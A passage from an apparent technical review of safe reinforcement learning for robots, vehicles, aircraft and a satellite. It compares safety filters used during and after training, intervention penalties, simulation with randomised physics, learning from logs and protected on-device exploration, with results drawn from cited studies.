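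Only the rollout filter prevented every violation. On Goal, the policies trained with either filter performed as well as the unfiltered soft actor-critic. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout filter earned clearly more reward than any other and learned faster, probably because driving fast near a wall without the filter ends many episodes in a collision. Learning was not noticeably faster on Goal, where the robot can often take a short route without coming near an obstacle.

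Constrained Policy Optimization earned much less reward within the training budget. With further training, it eventually matched the other methods on Goal and matched the value filter and the unfiltered baseline on Circle. Part of its slow start may be unrelated to filtering, since it cannot reuse old experience and its networks had 64 neurons per layer instead of 256.

The comparison of learning speed also leaves out the filter's own training. Its fallback controller had already trained for 2 million steps, while the tasks were limited to 100,000 and 150,000 steps. The violation counts cover only the task training. Because the filter does not depend on the task, an engineer can train it once and reuse it for several policies on the same robot with the same limits.

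Neither filter was perfect, so the results suggest that a good approximation can be enough. They do not show how much a more restrictive filter would reduce performance.

### Adding the filter only after training

The simplest approach is to train a policy without a safety filter and add one before the device goes into service. Gros and colleagues showed that this can reduce performance even with a perfect filter, because the safe action closest to the best unsafe action may not be the best safe action.

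Suppose two heaters share a limit of 2 kW, and the policy proposes running them at 2 kW and 1 kW. A shortfall of x kW loses x² points on the first heater and 9x² on the second, which heats a more sensitive room. A projecting filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, regardless of its value, so it cuts both heaters by 0.5 kW and loses 2.5 points. Cutting the first by 0.9 kW and the second by 0.1 kW would lose only 0.9 points. A policy trained with the filter could learn to propose this better combination itself. If the algorithm has learned the value of each action, it can also choose the most valuable safe action directly, as Gros and colleagues recommend.

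How much a safety filter reduces performance varies greatly. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Adding a filter to policies trained without one lowered their return by 8 to 22 points, out of a possible 250. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the unfiltered drone had been breaking the limits.

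The best of these policies, trained with a penalty for violations, scored 210 with the filter. The best policy trained with the filter in place scored 214, and both scores had a spread of about 14. On a real drone, where the maximum was 375, the corresponding scores were 312 and 316. A policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored only 264. A simple violation penalty could therefore provide most of the gain in these tests.

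The filter helped much more during training. Without it, the simulated drone broke limits in 67 to 83% of training steps. With the filter, and with episodes that started only where the filter could find a safe plan, the drone still broke limits in about 0.2% of steps, because the researchers had penalized the filter for breaking limits rather than forbidding it. The full method needed 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training to reach a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long to compute. With the slower, more detailed simulator used for the real drone, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

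### A robot game

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues found a much larger difference in a game between two four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the opponent's end of a small field first. In the asymmetric version, one robot attacks and the other defends. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

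Wu and colleagues trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained a policy with the filter in place. They compared this policy with four others trained without a filter, which they tested both with and without the same filter. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of games won, followed by the percentage without a safety violation.

| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter added |
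|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation ends the episode | 56.0, 84.2 | 51.3, 87.6 | 68.1, 69.7 | 46.0, 69.1 |
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8, 75.9 | 53.5, 89.2 | 51.4, 68.9 | 41.6, 76.6 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6, 65.3 | 40.5, 84.3 | 22.3, 46.9 | 30.6, 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2, 69.1 | 44.6, 91.5 | 63.0, 67.6 | 49.5, 75.7 |

The policy trained inside the filter won 76.5% of symmetric games and 77.5% of asymmetric ones, and it committed no violations in 90.0% and 87.9% of them, respectively. Adding the filter after training usually made the other four policies safer, but in the asymmetric game it lowered the win rates of three of them by between 10 and 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupted them often. The policy trained inside the filter had learned tactics that rarely triggered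 it.

The paper also extends the theorem to games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The learned filter was not perfect, since the robot still broke a rule in 10 to 12% of simulated games. How such errors affect the theorem is not yet known.

In trials against a human, the robot trained inside the filter scored in seven of ten attacks and succeeded in seven of ten defences. The best baseline scored in five attacks and succeeded in six defences. With ten trials each, these differences could easily be due to chance. The baselines also ran without a filter on the real robot, so only the simulated games separate the effect of training inside the filter from the effect of having a filter at all.

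### What the learner records

When the filter changes an action during training, the algorithm can store either the proposed action or the executed one with the result. If the cart's policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the filter instead brakes at 1.13 m/s², storing the proposal records that accelerating at 2 m/s² slowed the cart. That record would be wrong for the cart alone, but it is accurate for the cart with its filter, which is the device the policy will control.

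Algorithms such as PPO update the network by making its own actions more or less likely, so they need the action it proposed even when the safety filter brakes instead. Gros and colleagues proved that the basic form of this update is unbiased if it combines the probability of the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one.

Algorithms that reuse old experience can learn from the executed action, as they can from any other controller's data. But they then collect no data on the unsafe actions that the policy proposes, so their value estimates for those actions are guesses. If a guess is too high, the policy moves towards an action that the filter will block.

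*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. Storing the executed action helped when the filter projected proposals onto the nearest safe action, but hurt when it replaced them with random safe actions. These results are averages over all five algorithms, including two versions of PPO, for which storing the executed action is unsuitable in theory.

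When the algorithms stored the proposed action, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave better results on average than projection or masking. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the permitted range, so the learner tries actions there too often. Random replacement spreads the learner's experience over the whole range.

An engineer can also make a projecting filter the last layer of the policy network and train through it. Markgraf and colleagues proved that this has the same best return as treating the filter as part of the device, but the policy can learn less well. Moving an unsafe proposal straight towards the permitted range does not change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. When the filter is treated as part of the device, a value network has to learn from data that such moves have no effect, and its errors can leave a nonzero gradient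 that keeps the policy changing.

In tests on four simulated tasks with an algorithm that learns deterministic policies, training through the filter did clearly worse than the alternative on three tasks and slightly better on one. Versions with extra loss terms matched or beat the alternative, but they took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

### Penalising interventions

A penalty for corrections restores the signal that aliasing removes. The usual form subtracts

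w |a − φ(s, a)|²

from the reward, where w is a weight. At 4.59 m from the wall, proposing 2 m/s² now costs the cart about 9.8w points and coasting costs about 1.3w, so the learner can tell which proposal was closer to a permitted one.

A penalty for actions that the filter has to correct does not have to outweigh the gains from unsafe behaviour, because the filter already prevents that behaviour. With a perfect filter, the penalty also leaves the best achievable return unchanged, because the best safe policy can propose only safe actions and is then never penalised.

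Krasowski and colleagues found that adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, both with projection and with random replacement. These filtered policies also did better than the average unfiltered one. With an algorithm that acts partly at random, Markgraf and colleagues found that a penalty improved performance a lot on two balancing tasks and a little in energy management, but made it slightly worse on a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles. A policy that acts partly at random will sometimes propose an unsafe action when it is near a limit, so a penalty can keep it further away than necessary.

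The penalty also reduces chattering, or abrupt changes in the commands. In the simulated drone tests, chattering was worst, with a score of 16.4, when the researchers trained the policy without any penalty and added the filter afterwards. Training with the filter and a correction weight of 1 reduced the score to 7.5, and a weight of 10 reduced it to 3.8. But a policy trained without the filter, with a moderate penalty for violations, scored 4.7, so much of the smoothness comes from penalising unsafe behaviour in some form.

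### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

A policy trained with a safety filter can perform badly without it. In the cart example, always proposing full acceleration is optimal with the filter in place, but if the filter fails at the start of the 50 m trip, the cart hits the wall at 14 m/s. Training did not discourage this policy because the filter corrected every dangerous proposal without reducing the reward.

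Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect by removing the filter from drones that had trained with it.

| Weight on corrections | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the best performance in normal use, but the policy was almost useless without the filter. A weight of 10 removed most of this dependence on the filter and lowered performance by only about 3 points, although the unfiltered returns varied widely, with a spread of 50. Every policy still broke limits without the filter, even with the largest weight, so a penalty does not make it safe to remove the filter.

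A policy's dependence on the filter matters less if the filter always runs, but real filters can miss a deadline or use a faulty measurement. When that happens, the cart has some protection only if the policy brakes in time by itself. Losing three points of return out of 214 is a small sacrifice for this protection. Engineers can easily measure the dependence by switching the filter off in the simulator.

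Engineers should also expect to retrain the policy when they change the filter. If they tighten the cart's filter for a wet track, the policy has to work with a filter it never trained with, as if they had added the filter after training.

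## Can the policy learn on the real machine?

A policy that learns only by trial and error has to damage the machine to find out which actions are harmful. A simulator or records of earlier operation can supply that knowledge instead. Without them, a protective controller has to stay in place while the policy learns on the device. Each approach has gaps, so researchers often combine them.

### Simulation with varied physics

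Most of the policies described so far learned in a simulator. The difference between the simulator and the real device, called the simulation gap, matters especially for constraints because training for maximum reward leaves little safety margin. A cart that has learned to brake from 4 m/s at the last safe moment hits the real wall at 0.9 m/s if its brakes are 5% weaker than the simulated ones, and at 1.3 m/s if they are equally strong but respond 0.1 s late.

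Domain randomisation addresses this by changing the simulator's physics from episode to episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) varied the pole length and motor strength in a balancing task, and the friction and hip motors of a simulated humanoid. If the cart's simulated braking varies between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s² and the policy cannot tell how strong it is, the policy has to start braking 5 m from the wall to stop in time in every episode.

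A budget on average cost weakens this protection. If the designer allows collisions in 5% of episodes, the policy can start braking at 4.88 m, which is early enough for the 95% of simulated carts whose brakes deliver at least 1.64 m/s². But a real cart has the same brakes on every run, so if they deliver only 1.6 m/s², it hits the wall every time. In their simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues therefore used a more cautious method that adds to the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree about the next state.

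Randomising a model's parameters can prepare a policy for unknown values of those parameters, but not for effects the model leaves out. In one racing test, Wendl and colleagues trained a policy on a car model that ignored the interaction between tyres and ground, then ran it on a model that included it. Varying the simpler model's parameters would not have taught the policy about skidding.

### Learning from logs

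Engineers who have records of a machine's states and actions can train a policy without running the machine, as researchers have done with records from past fusion experiments. One common method is to fit a model to the records and train the policy in that model. Because the records come from the real machine, the model can be accurate where there is plenty of data.

A careful operator avoids the states that matter most for safety, so the logs lack them. Suppose the cart's logs come from a driver who never exceeded 2 m/s. They contain no collisions and no stops from 4 m/s. A network fitted to these logs still gives a prediction for 4 m/s, but no data have corrected it. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, warn that a model learned from few unsafe examples can classify unsafe actions as safe in unfamiliar situations. Training then makes the error worse, because it favours actions whose returns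 the model overestimates.

The usual remedy is to lower the reward and raise the cost wherever the model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues used this method to train a cautious policy for a real miniature race car from 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. Logged data can also help protect a policy while it learns. Gronauer and Schmoeller da Roza (2024) fitted a group of models to data from a safe controller, then used them to plan corrections to the learner's actions, which reduced violations.

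Pessimism keeps the policy close to the behavior recorded in the logs, so finding out whether the cart can safely go faster requires driving it faster than it went in the logs.

### Simple protection on the device

Learning on the device can start with fixed limits. In *ENPIRE* (2026), robots learn within limits on their position and motion. Breaking a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on geometric rules. Such rules suit a slow arm over a table because it can stop almost at once. For the cart, they would have to account for the stopping distance.

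Another design gives the learner only safe choices. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), each action selects a feedback controller from a small library. Every controller keeps the aircraft's tracking error within a certified set, so any sequence of choices is safe, including random ones. The drawback is that the policy can never do anything outside the library.

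Geometric rules are not enough when safety depends on contact. Shithil and Liu trained a Franka robot arm to insert a USB plug, a task in which pushing at the wrong angle can damage the parts. One network estimates both the risk of each proposed action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, a recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy learned beforehand from people who used remote control to steer the arm from near-failures back to safer positions.

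Across this task and two simulated ones, the method caused 13.4 to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning. Violations can still occur because the risk estimates and the recovery policy come from limited data.

### Exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, starts with a policy that already does the task slowly but safely. This policy, called the prior, can come from a simulator or from logs. A second policy explores, and the prior takes over whenever exploring could exceed the safety budget.

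To decide whether to carry out a proposed action, the method learns a model of the device as a group of neural networks, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. At each step, it adds the cost so far in the run, the predicted cost if the prior takes over after the proposed action, and an allowance for the model's uncertainty. If the total is below the budget, the device carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior chooses the action.

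Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 point and the budget is 0.1. At the start of a run, the cart is 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s and the exploring policy proposes coasting. The predicted cost is 0.02 and the allowance for uncertainty is 0.12. Their total, 0.14, is over the budget, so the prior brakes instead. After more runs, the model predicts braking more accurately, so the allowance falls to 0.05. The total is now 0.07, which is within the budget, so the cart may coast.

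After each run on the device, the algorithm updates the model and trains the exploring policy inside it. A simulated run ends at the point where the prior would take over, and the exploring policy receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior would earn from there. If that estimate is 60 points, training favours a safe route worth 80 over letting the prior take over, but not one worth 50. A bonus for states where the model is uncertain encourages the policy to collect data there. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, safety costs remained high in two simulated tasks, because the policy had no incentive to avoid states where the prior would take over.

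Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, and that the average shortfall from the best permitted policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the real device behaves within the model's stated uncertainty. The prior must also meet the budget on the real device and be at least as safe from every state as the best permitted policy. If the cart's prior brakes too late on the real track, switching to it may not prevent a collision.

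The method was tested on the real race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. With a prior from a simulator, the average cost in five repetitions stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the final policy earned about twice the prior's reward. The method also improved on a prior trained on ten minutes of logs, again within the budget.

The budget allowed some contact. Hitting a tyre used more of it the faster the car was moving, so a gentle touch used little. This suits a model car, but a full-size car near pedestrians would need a constraint on every step. Wendl and colleagues list constraints on particular states that hold with high probability as future work.

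A prior that can do the task is more useful than one that only stops the device. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and compared their prior with a hand-written braking manoeuvre. Both kept the cost within the budget, but the robot learned more slowly with the braking manoeuvre. Learners that started from random weights did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with a prior as backup.

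### Projecting onto a set computed in advance

A hard limit calls for a filter that checks every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) do the heavy computation before training, using model predictive control (MPC) and a model of the device to work out which combinations of state and action keep it in its safe set. During training and afterwards, a filter projects each unsafe proposed action onto the permitted ones.

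For the cart, the result could be a table of distances, speeds and accelerations. The filter looks up the answer instead of solving an optimisation problem in every control period, so it can keep up with fast machines.

In their 2026 test, Schäfer and colleagues used a physical, nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom, meaning it can move in only one way. The policy explored successfully on the device, and training converged stably. An earlier study by Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2024), *Comparison of Model Predictive Control and Proximal Policy Optimization*, used a Quanser Aero 2, a beam with fans that can serve as a one-axis helicopter.

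The result supports the method for small devices, where engineers can compute the whole set. A table of that set exceeds a computer's memory even sooner than a reachability grid does, because it covers actions as well as states.

The same kind of model can instead supply a penalty during training. In *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026) used the model to simulate a few steps ahead and penalised the policy for predicted violations, so it could learn from a violation without committing it. This substantially reduced violations on a simulated one-axis helicopter, but a penalty does not block an unsafe action.

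### Blending the learned and the safe action

Abrupt corrections can disrupt learning on the device, particularly if the fallback controller aims for a different state than the task requires. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* demonstrates this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller held the cart at the centre, while the task was to hold it 10 or 20 cm to one side. With hard switching, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the learner's estimates of future reward became unstable.

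The method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, called AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

executed action = (1 − w) × learned action + w × safe action

The weight w depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the certified set and 0 at its edge:

w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (eᵖ − 1)

At the edge, w is 1 and the fallback controller has full control. The network learns the sharpness p, between 1 and 25, along with the task. Suppose the cart's policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the fallback controller proposes braking at 2 m/s², and p is 5. When m is 0.5, w is 0.08 and the cart accelerates at 1.7 m/s². When m is 0.1, w is 0.60 and it brakes at 0.4 m/s². The learner's random variation for exploration also shrinks, by 60% in the second case.

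The table compares hard switching with blending in simulation, using the same fallback controller and five random seeds. Each cell gives the return, then the average number of violations.

| Task | Hard switching | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 384.5, 0 | 477.7, 0 |
| Glucose control | −124.0, 0 | −131.2, 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5, 50.0 | 740.8, 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5, 0.2 | 2,015.2, 0 |

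For the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, the fallback controller took full control once half of the margin was gone. When it took full control only once the whole margin was gone, blending averaged one violation on each task. The four-legged robot's return rose to 3,485, while the quadrotor's fell to 498. The results therefore depend on a threshold the engineer has to choose.

The researchers also trained the policy on a real cart with a pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, ran the policy 50 times a second, and a workstation periodically sent it new weights. In three runs, performance improved while the cart operated safely, and the fallback controller's share of the control action shrank. The simulated version trained for 200,000 steps, which would take 67 minutes at 50 steps a second.

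A cart with a pole has four state variables and a well-known model, so a good fallback controller is easy to compute. The method would be harder to use on a machine without such a controller.

### Should the policy keep learning?

Learning on the device can correct for differences that no simulator includes. Garg (2026) used protected exploration to tune an electric vehicle's heat pump on a test bench. A statistical model and a barrier function set the direction and size of each trial change. As temperature and humidity varied, the heat pump's efficiency came within 2% of the true optimum. A policy that keeps learning in service could also adapt as parts wear.

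Every update produces a different policy, so earlier tests no longer apply directly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantees for policies that learn without a model of the device, so testing is the main evidence of their safety. Confirming a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At one minute per run, that would take 50 hours, which is too long for a policy that changes every night.

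Engineers can test a fixed safety filter once and let the policy behind it keep learning on the real machine. However, as a vehicle's brakes wear, the policy may learn to brake earlier while the filter is still set for the brakes' original strength. A sensible rule would let software lower that setting between trips but let only an engineer raise it, after a brake test.

Learning can also work against the filter. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a learned controller that corrects differences between an aircraft and a reference model. When the filter restrains the aircraft, this difference grows, and the learned controller opposes the filter more strongly. The controller's adjustable parameters then rise to their limits, which can make the aircraft less stable. Including the filter's corrections in the reference model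 prevents this.

A policy can adapt somewhat without changing its weights. A network with memory, trained on varied brakes, can estimate how well the brakes work from the cart's recent motion and adjust its braking point. Because its weights stay fixed, engineers can test the network once, but the results apply only to the range of brakes they tested.

For slower or larger changes, engineers can let the policy learn in supervised sessions, then freeze it and test it before it returns to service. Brakes usually wear over months, so occasional sessions are enough. Learning during normal operation makes more sense for a heat pump than for a vehicle, because a poor heat pump setting wastes some energy and fixed limits protect the equipment, while a vehicle could hit someone.

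## What has been shown on robots and vehicles?

Most trained policies that have run on real robots and vehicles learned in a simulator, and their weights stayed fixed when they ran on the hardware. Some relied on training alone to keep them within their limits, while others had an independent filter. The most informative tests run the same policy on the same machine with and without a filter, as Muraccioli and colleagues did in July 2026 with a robot arm and a humanoid.

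### A robot arm

The arm was a Kinova Gen3 with seven joints. Other researchers had trained its policy without safety constraints. The policy moves the end of the arm to a target by setting joint positions 100 times a second. The barrier-function filter ran 1,000 times a second and enforced the manufacturer's joint limits. Muraccioli and colleagues tested two versions of the filter, one that keeps the torques as close as possible to those the policy would have produced and one that does the same for the joints' accelerations.

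In the first test, the arm moved back and forth ten times between two points 20 cm apart, stopping for five seconds at each. The motion stayed within all the limits, so an ideal filter would not have changed it. The filtered paths differed from the average unfiltered path by about as much as the unfiltered paths differed from one another. Any extra deviation was below 0.5 mm, according to a statistical test.

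In the second test, the arm started from the manufacturer's default pose, which the policy had not encountered in training. Without the filter, a joint went past its limit and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With either version of the filter, the arm stayed within all its limits.

These limits are fixed numbers for quantities that the arm's own sensors measure. Contact with other objects is harder to control. In Shithil and Liu's USB plug task, for example, some unsafe events remained.

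### Legged robots that rely on training

Designers of walking robots often write rewards with a dozen terms and tune the weights by hand. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, replaced much of this tuning with constraints, which left a single reward coefficient to adjust. They trained controllers for several legged robots of different shapes and tested the controllers in simulation and on real robots.

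*CaT* reports detailed hardware results for the four-legged robot Solo-12. The researchers used more than 60 constraints, including a limit of 3 newton-metres on the torque at each joint. Training took ten hours on one graphics processor. The policy then ran 50 times a second on a Raspberry Pi, and a simple joint controller turned its commands into torques.

The robot had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and climb a 24 cm platform almost as high as the robot. The researchers trained each version of the policy four times and tested each resulting policy ten times on every obstacle. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the share of time that at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

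| Obstacle | Reward for matching the commanded speed | Commanded speed as a constraint | Walking-style rules on every surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100%, 0.08% | 97.5%, 0.5% | 50%, 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%, 0.3% | 85%, 1.8% | 40%, 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%, 0.3% | 95%, 1.2% | 30%, 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5%, 1.1% | 85%, 3.4% | 17.5%, 5.4% |

On average, the first version exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, or about 0.3 seconds per minute. The second version succeeded in 90.6% of attempts, compared with 79.4% for the first, but spent more than three times as long above the limit. Most of the difference in success came from the sideways stairs, which the robot with the first version often did not try to climb.

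The third version did worst on both measures. For example, its style rules required the robot to keep its body level, which is impossible when climbing onto a platform. The other two versions applied these rules only on flat ground. Adding constraints that conflict with the task can therefore increase violations.

A simulated robot never learned to walk when training strictly enforced every constraint from the start, removing all later reward after any violation. This is probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit.

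The tests on the real robot did not include errors in perceiving the terrain. External cameras tracked the robot's position, and software used that position to look up the height of the surrounding ground on a map of the course.

Tachyon 3, the robot with six wheeled legs that learned from constraints alone how to stand up, also used a policy trained only in simulation. Ishihara and colleagues tested the real robot from 19 starting poses, nine of them chosen to be difficult, and it stood up every time. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence).

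In simulation, adding the constraint on hip speed reduced the highest hip speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, against a limit of 2. With all five constraints, the robot's body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. PPO-Lagrangian and the termination method from *CaT* both failed to learn this task, so a method that works on one legged robot may not work on another.

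### A humanoid with a filter

The second robot Muraccioli and colleagues used was the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. They used the termination method from *CaT* to train its walking policy to respect limits on joint position and torque and to keep its ankles apart. The filter enforced the same limits, along with limits on joint speed and on collisions between other body parts.

The test on the real robot lasted about a minute with the policy alone and about a minute with each version of the filter. The robot's commanded speed was zero, but it drifted as it stepped. The table gives violations per second.

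| Limit | Policy alone | Filter that preserves torque | Filter that preserves acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training did not reliably keep the policy within the torque limit. Even in simulation, it exceeded the limit about three times a second, and about nine times a second on the real robot. Both versions of the filter eliminated torque violations on the real robot.

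Neither version clearly affected joint speed. With only a minute of data for each, the differences in that row could be due to chance. In simulation, the joints stayed within their speed limits even without the filter, so the violations on the real robot probably came from differences between it and the model. The manufacturer's model had the robot's mass wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of its weight, and the researchers could correct this only roughly. The robot also has no force sensors in its feet, so the filter had to estimate the force of each step from the torque at the knees.

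Muraccioli and colleagues derive a bound on how far such errors can push a joint past its speed limit. If the errors add at most δ to the joint's acceleration, the joint exceeds the limit by at most δ/λ, where λ sets how quickly the joint may approach the limit. With λ = 10 per second, an error of 5 rad/s² could push the joint 0.5 rad/s over the limit. An engineer could compensate by giving the filter a lower speed limit, but would need to know δ.

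The researchers ran the riskier tests only in simulation. When they commanded fast walking, 84% of the unfiltered runs ended with a joint beyond its limit and 16% with a collision between body parts. The filter prevented both, but it has no constraint that keeps the robot upright, and every filtered run ended in a fall, typically after about three seconds. On uneven ground, the robot lasted 10 to 11 seconds on average, with or without the filter.

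### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and outputs movements for a robot. The robot often has to avoid obstacles that nobody listed in advance, so it must identify them from images.

SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds safety constraints to the training of these models. *ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that training that limits the average safety cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method trains a second network to estimate from images whether the robot can still avoid failure. Training then maximises the reward where failure is avoidable and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, this method reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and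 raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a model that predicts future video frames and uses them to estimate the risk of collision. The policy can then learn from predicted collisions instead of real ones.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS without changing the model's training. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. The software then fits an ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's hand. The filter makes the smallest change to each movement that keeps the two ellipsoids apart, which takes about 0.4 ms.

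Hu and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The robot avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without the filter and 68.9% with it. The task success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles over in front of the objects it had to pick up.

The robot had a collision in 31% of episodes with AEGIS, although the method is proven to prevent collisions between the hand and the obstacle provided the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Hu and colleagues mainly blame the steps before the filter, which sometimes selected the wrong object, estimated its position incorrectly or underestimated its size. For example, the software removes stray measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, and some of these may belong to the object. The filter also protects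 only the hand, so the rest of the arm can hit something.

On the longest tasks, the filter lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. It can lift the arm to heights that were rare in the model's training data, and the model may then fail to resume the task. This is another drawback of adding a filter only after training.

There is much less evidence from hardware. Hu and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm in two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. The arm hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the researchers showed the results on video and gave no collision rates.

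### Cars and aircraft

The physical cars in the earlier sections were miniatures. Clement and colleagues' car had no violations and Wendl and colleagues' car stayed within its safety budget, but neither result shows how a full-size car would perform around other drivers.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety filter on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with a pilot on board, over five flights in September 2024. The pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force (acceleration as a multiple of normal gravity).

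The filter repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre, usually a level 180-degree turn, and computes how close the aircraft would come to a limit. Like AutoSafe, it then blends the pilot's command with the fallback command, giving the fallback more weight as the margin shrinks.

The aircraft completed all 14 planned tests. It stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb or dive past those altitudes. It also stayed out of a forbidden area when the pilot steered towards it, including during a ten-minute test in which the pilot tried repeatedly to enter it.

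The filter restricted the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured value briefly went past these limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response to a command is more complicated than the filter's model of it. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the commanded limit or using a better model.

The tests also revealed problems within the permitted region. The aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly. The filter could not prevent this because its model left out changes in airspeed and no constraint covered them. Singletary and colleagues propose limiting pitch and the wing's angle to the airflow to reduce these losses of speed.

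These tests used human pilots, so they tested the filter but not a trained policy. Trained controllers have flown the same aircraft in other programmes. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VISTA flights for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and a separate effort that got a new kind of neural network flying within six months.

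*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a barrier-function filter to the output of a trained neural network in a detailed simulation of the VISTA aircraft. The simulated aircraft stayed within its limits after the researchers tuned the filter.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a trained controller flies one aircraft into formation with another. The plan's protections include a filter, automatic safety trips and a safety pilot on board who can take control at any time.

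### Spacecraft

A small satellite has flown with both a trained controller and an independent safety system. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched into orbit in January 2025. The policy turns the satellite by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels.

The satellite's "Safety Cage" limits the wheels' torque and speed. A monitoring module also compares the satellite's measurements with limits that operators can change. One is a maximum rotation rate of 20° per second, because faster rotation could strain the antennas. If a measurement exceeds a limit, the module switches the controller off and lets the satellite drift. This fallback needs no calculation or working actuators, and it is safe because the solar panels supply enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

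The policy was first trained without a limit on rotation, so a large turn could have triggered a shutdown. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it further with a penalty for rotating faster than 10° per second. The penalty makes shutdowns less likely, but the Safety Cage still enforces the actual limit.

In the first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, the satellite turned to within 1° of its target in 114 seconds and stayed there for more than four minutes. On 17 December, the further-trained policy completed seven turns in one session of about 15 minutes, each taking 44 to 96 seconds. The Safety Cage cannot have shut the controller down during that session, because operators would have had to reset it before the next turn. The researchers measured the pointing error with gyroscopes alone, so they had no independent check on the measurements.

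The real wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. They could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and one sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds. These faults delayed some turns, but the policy still completed them. In another test, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the wheel had not sped up. Near the wheel's speed limit, such a reading could have shut down a controller that was working properly.

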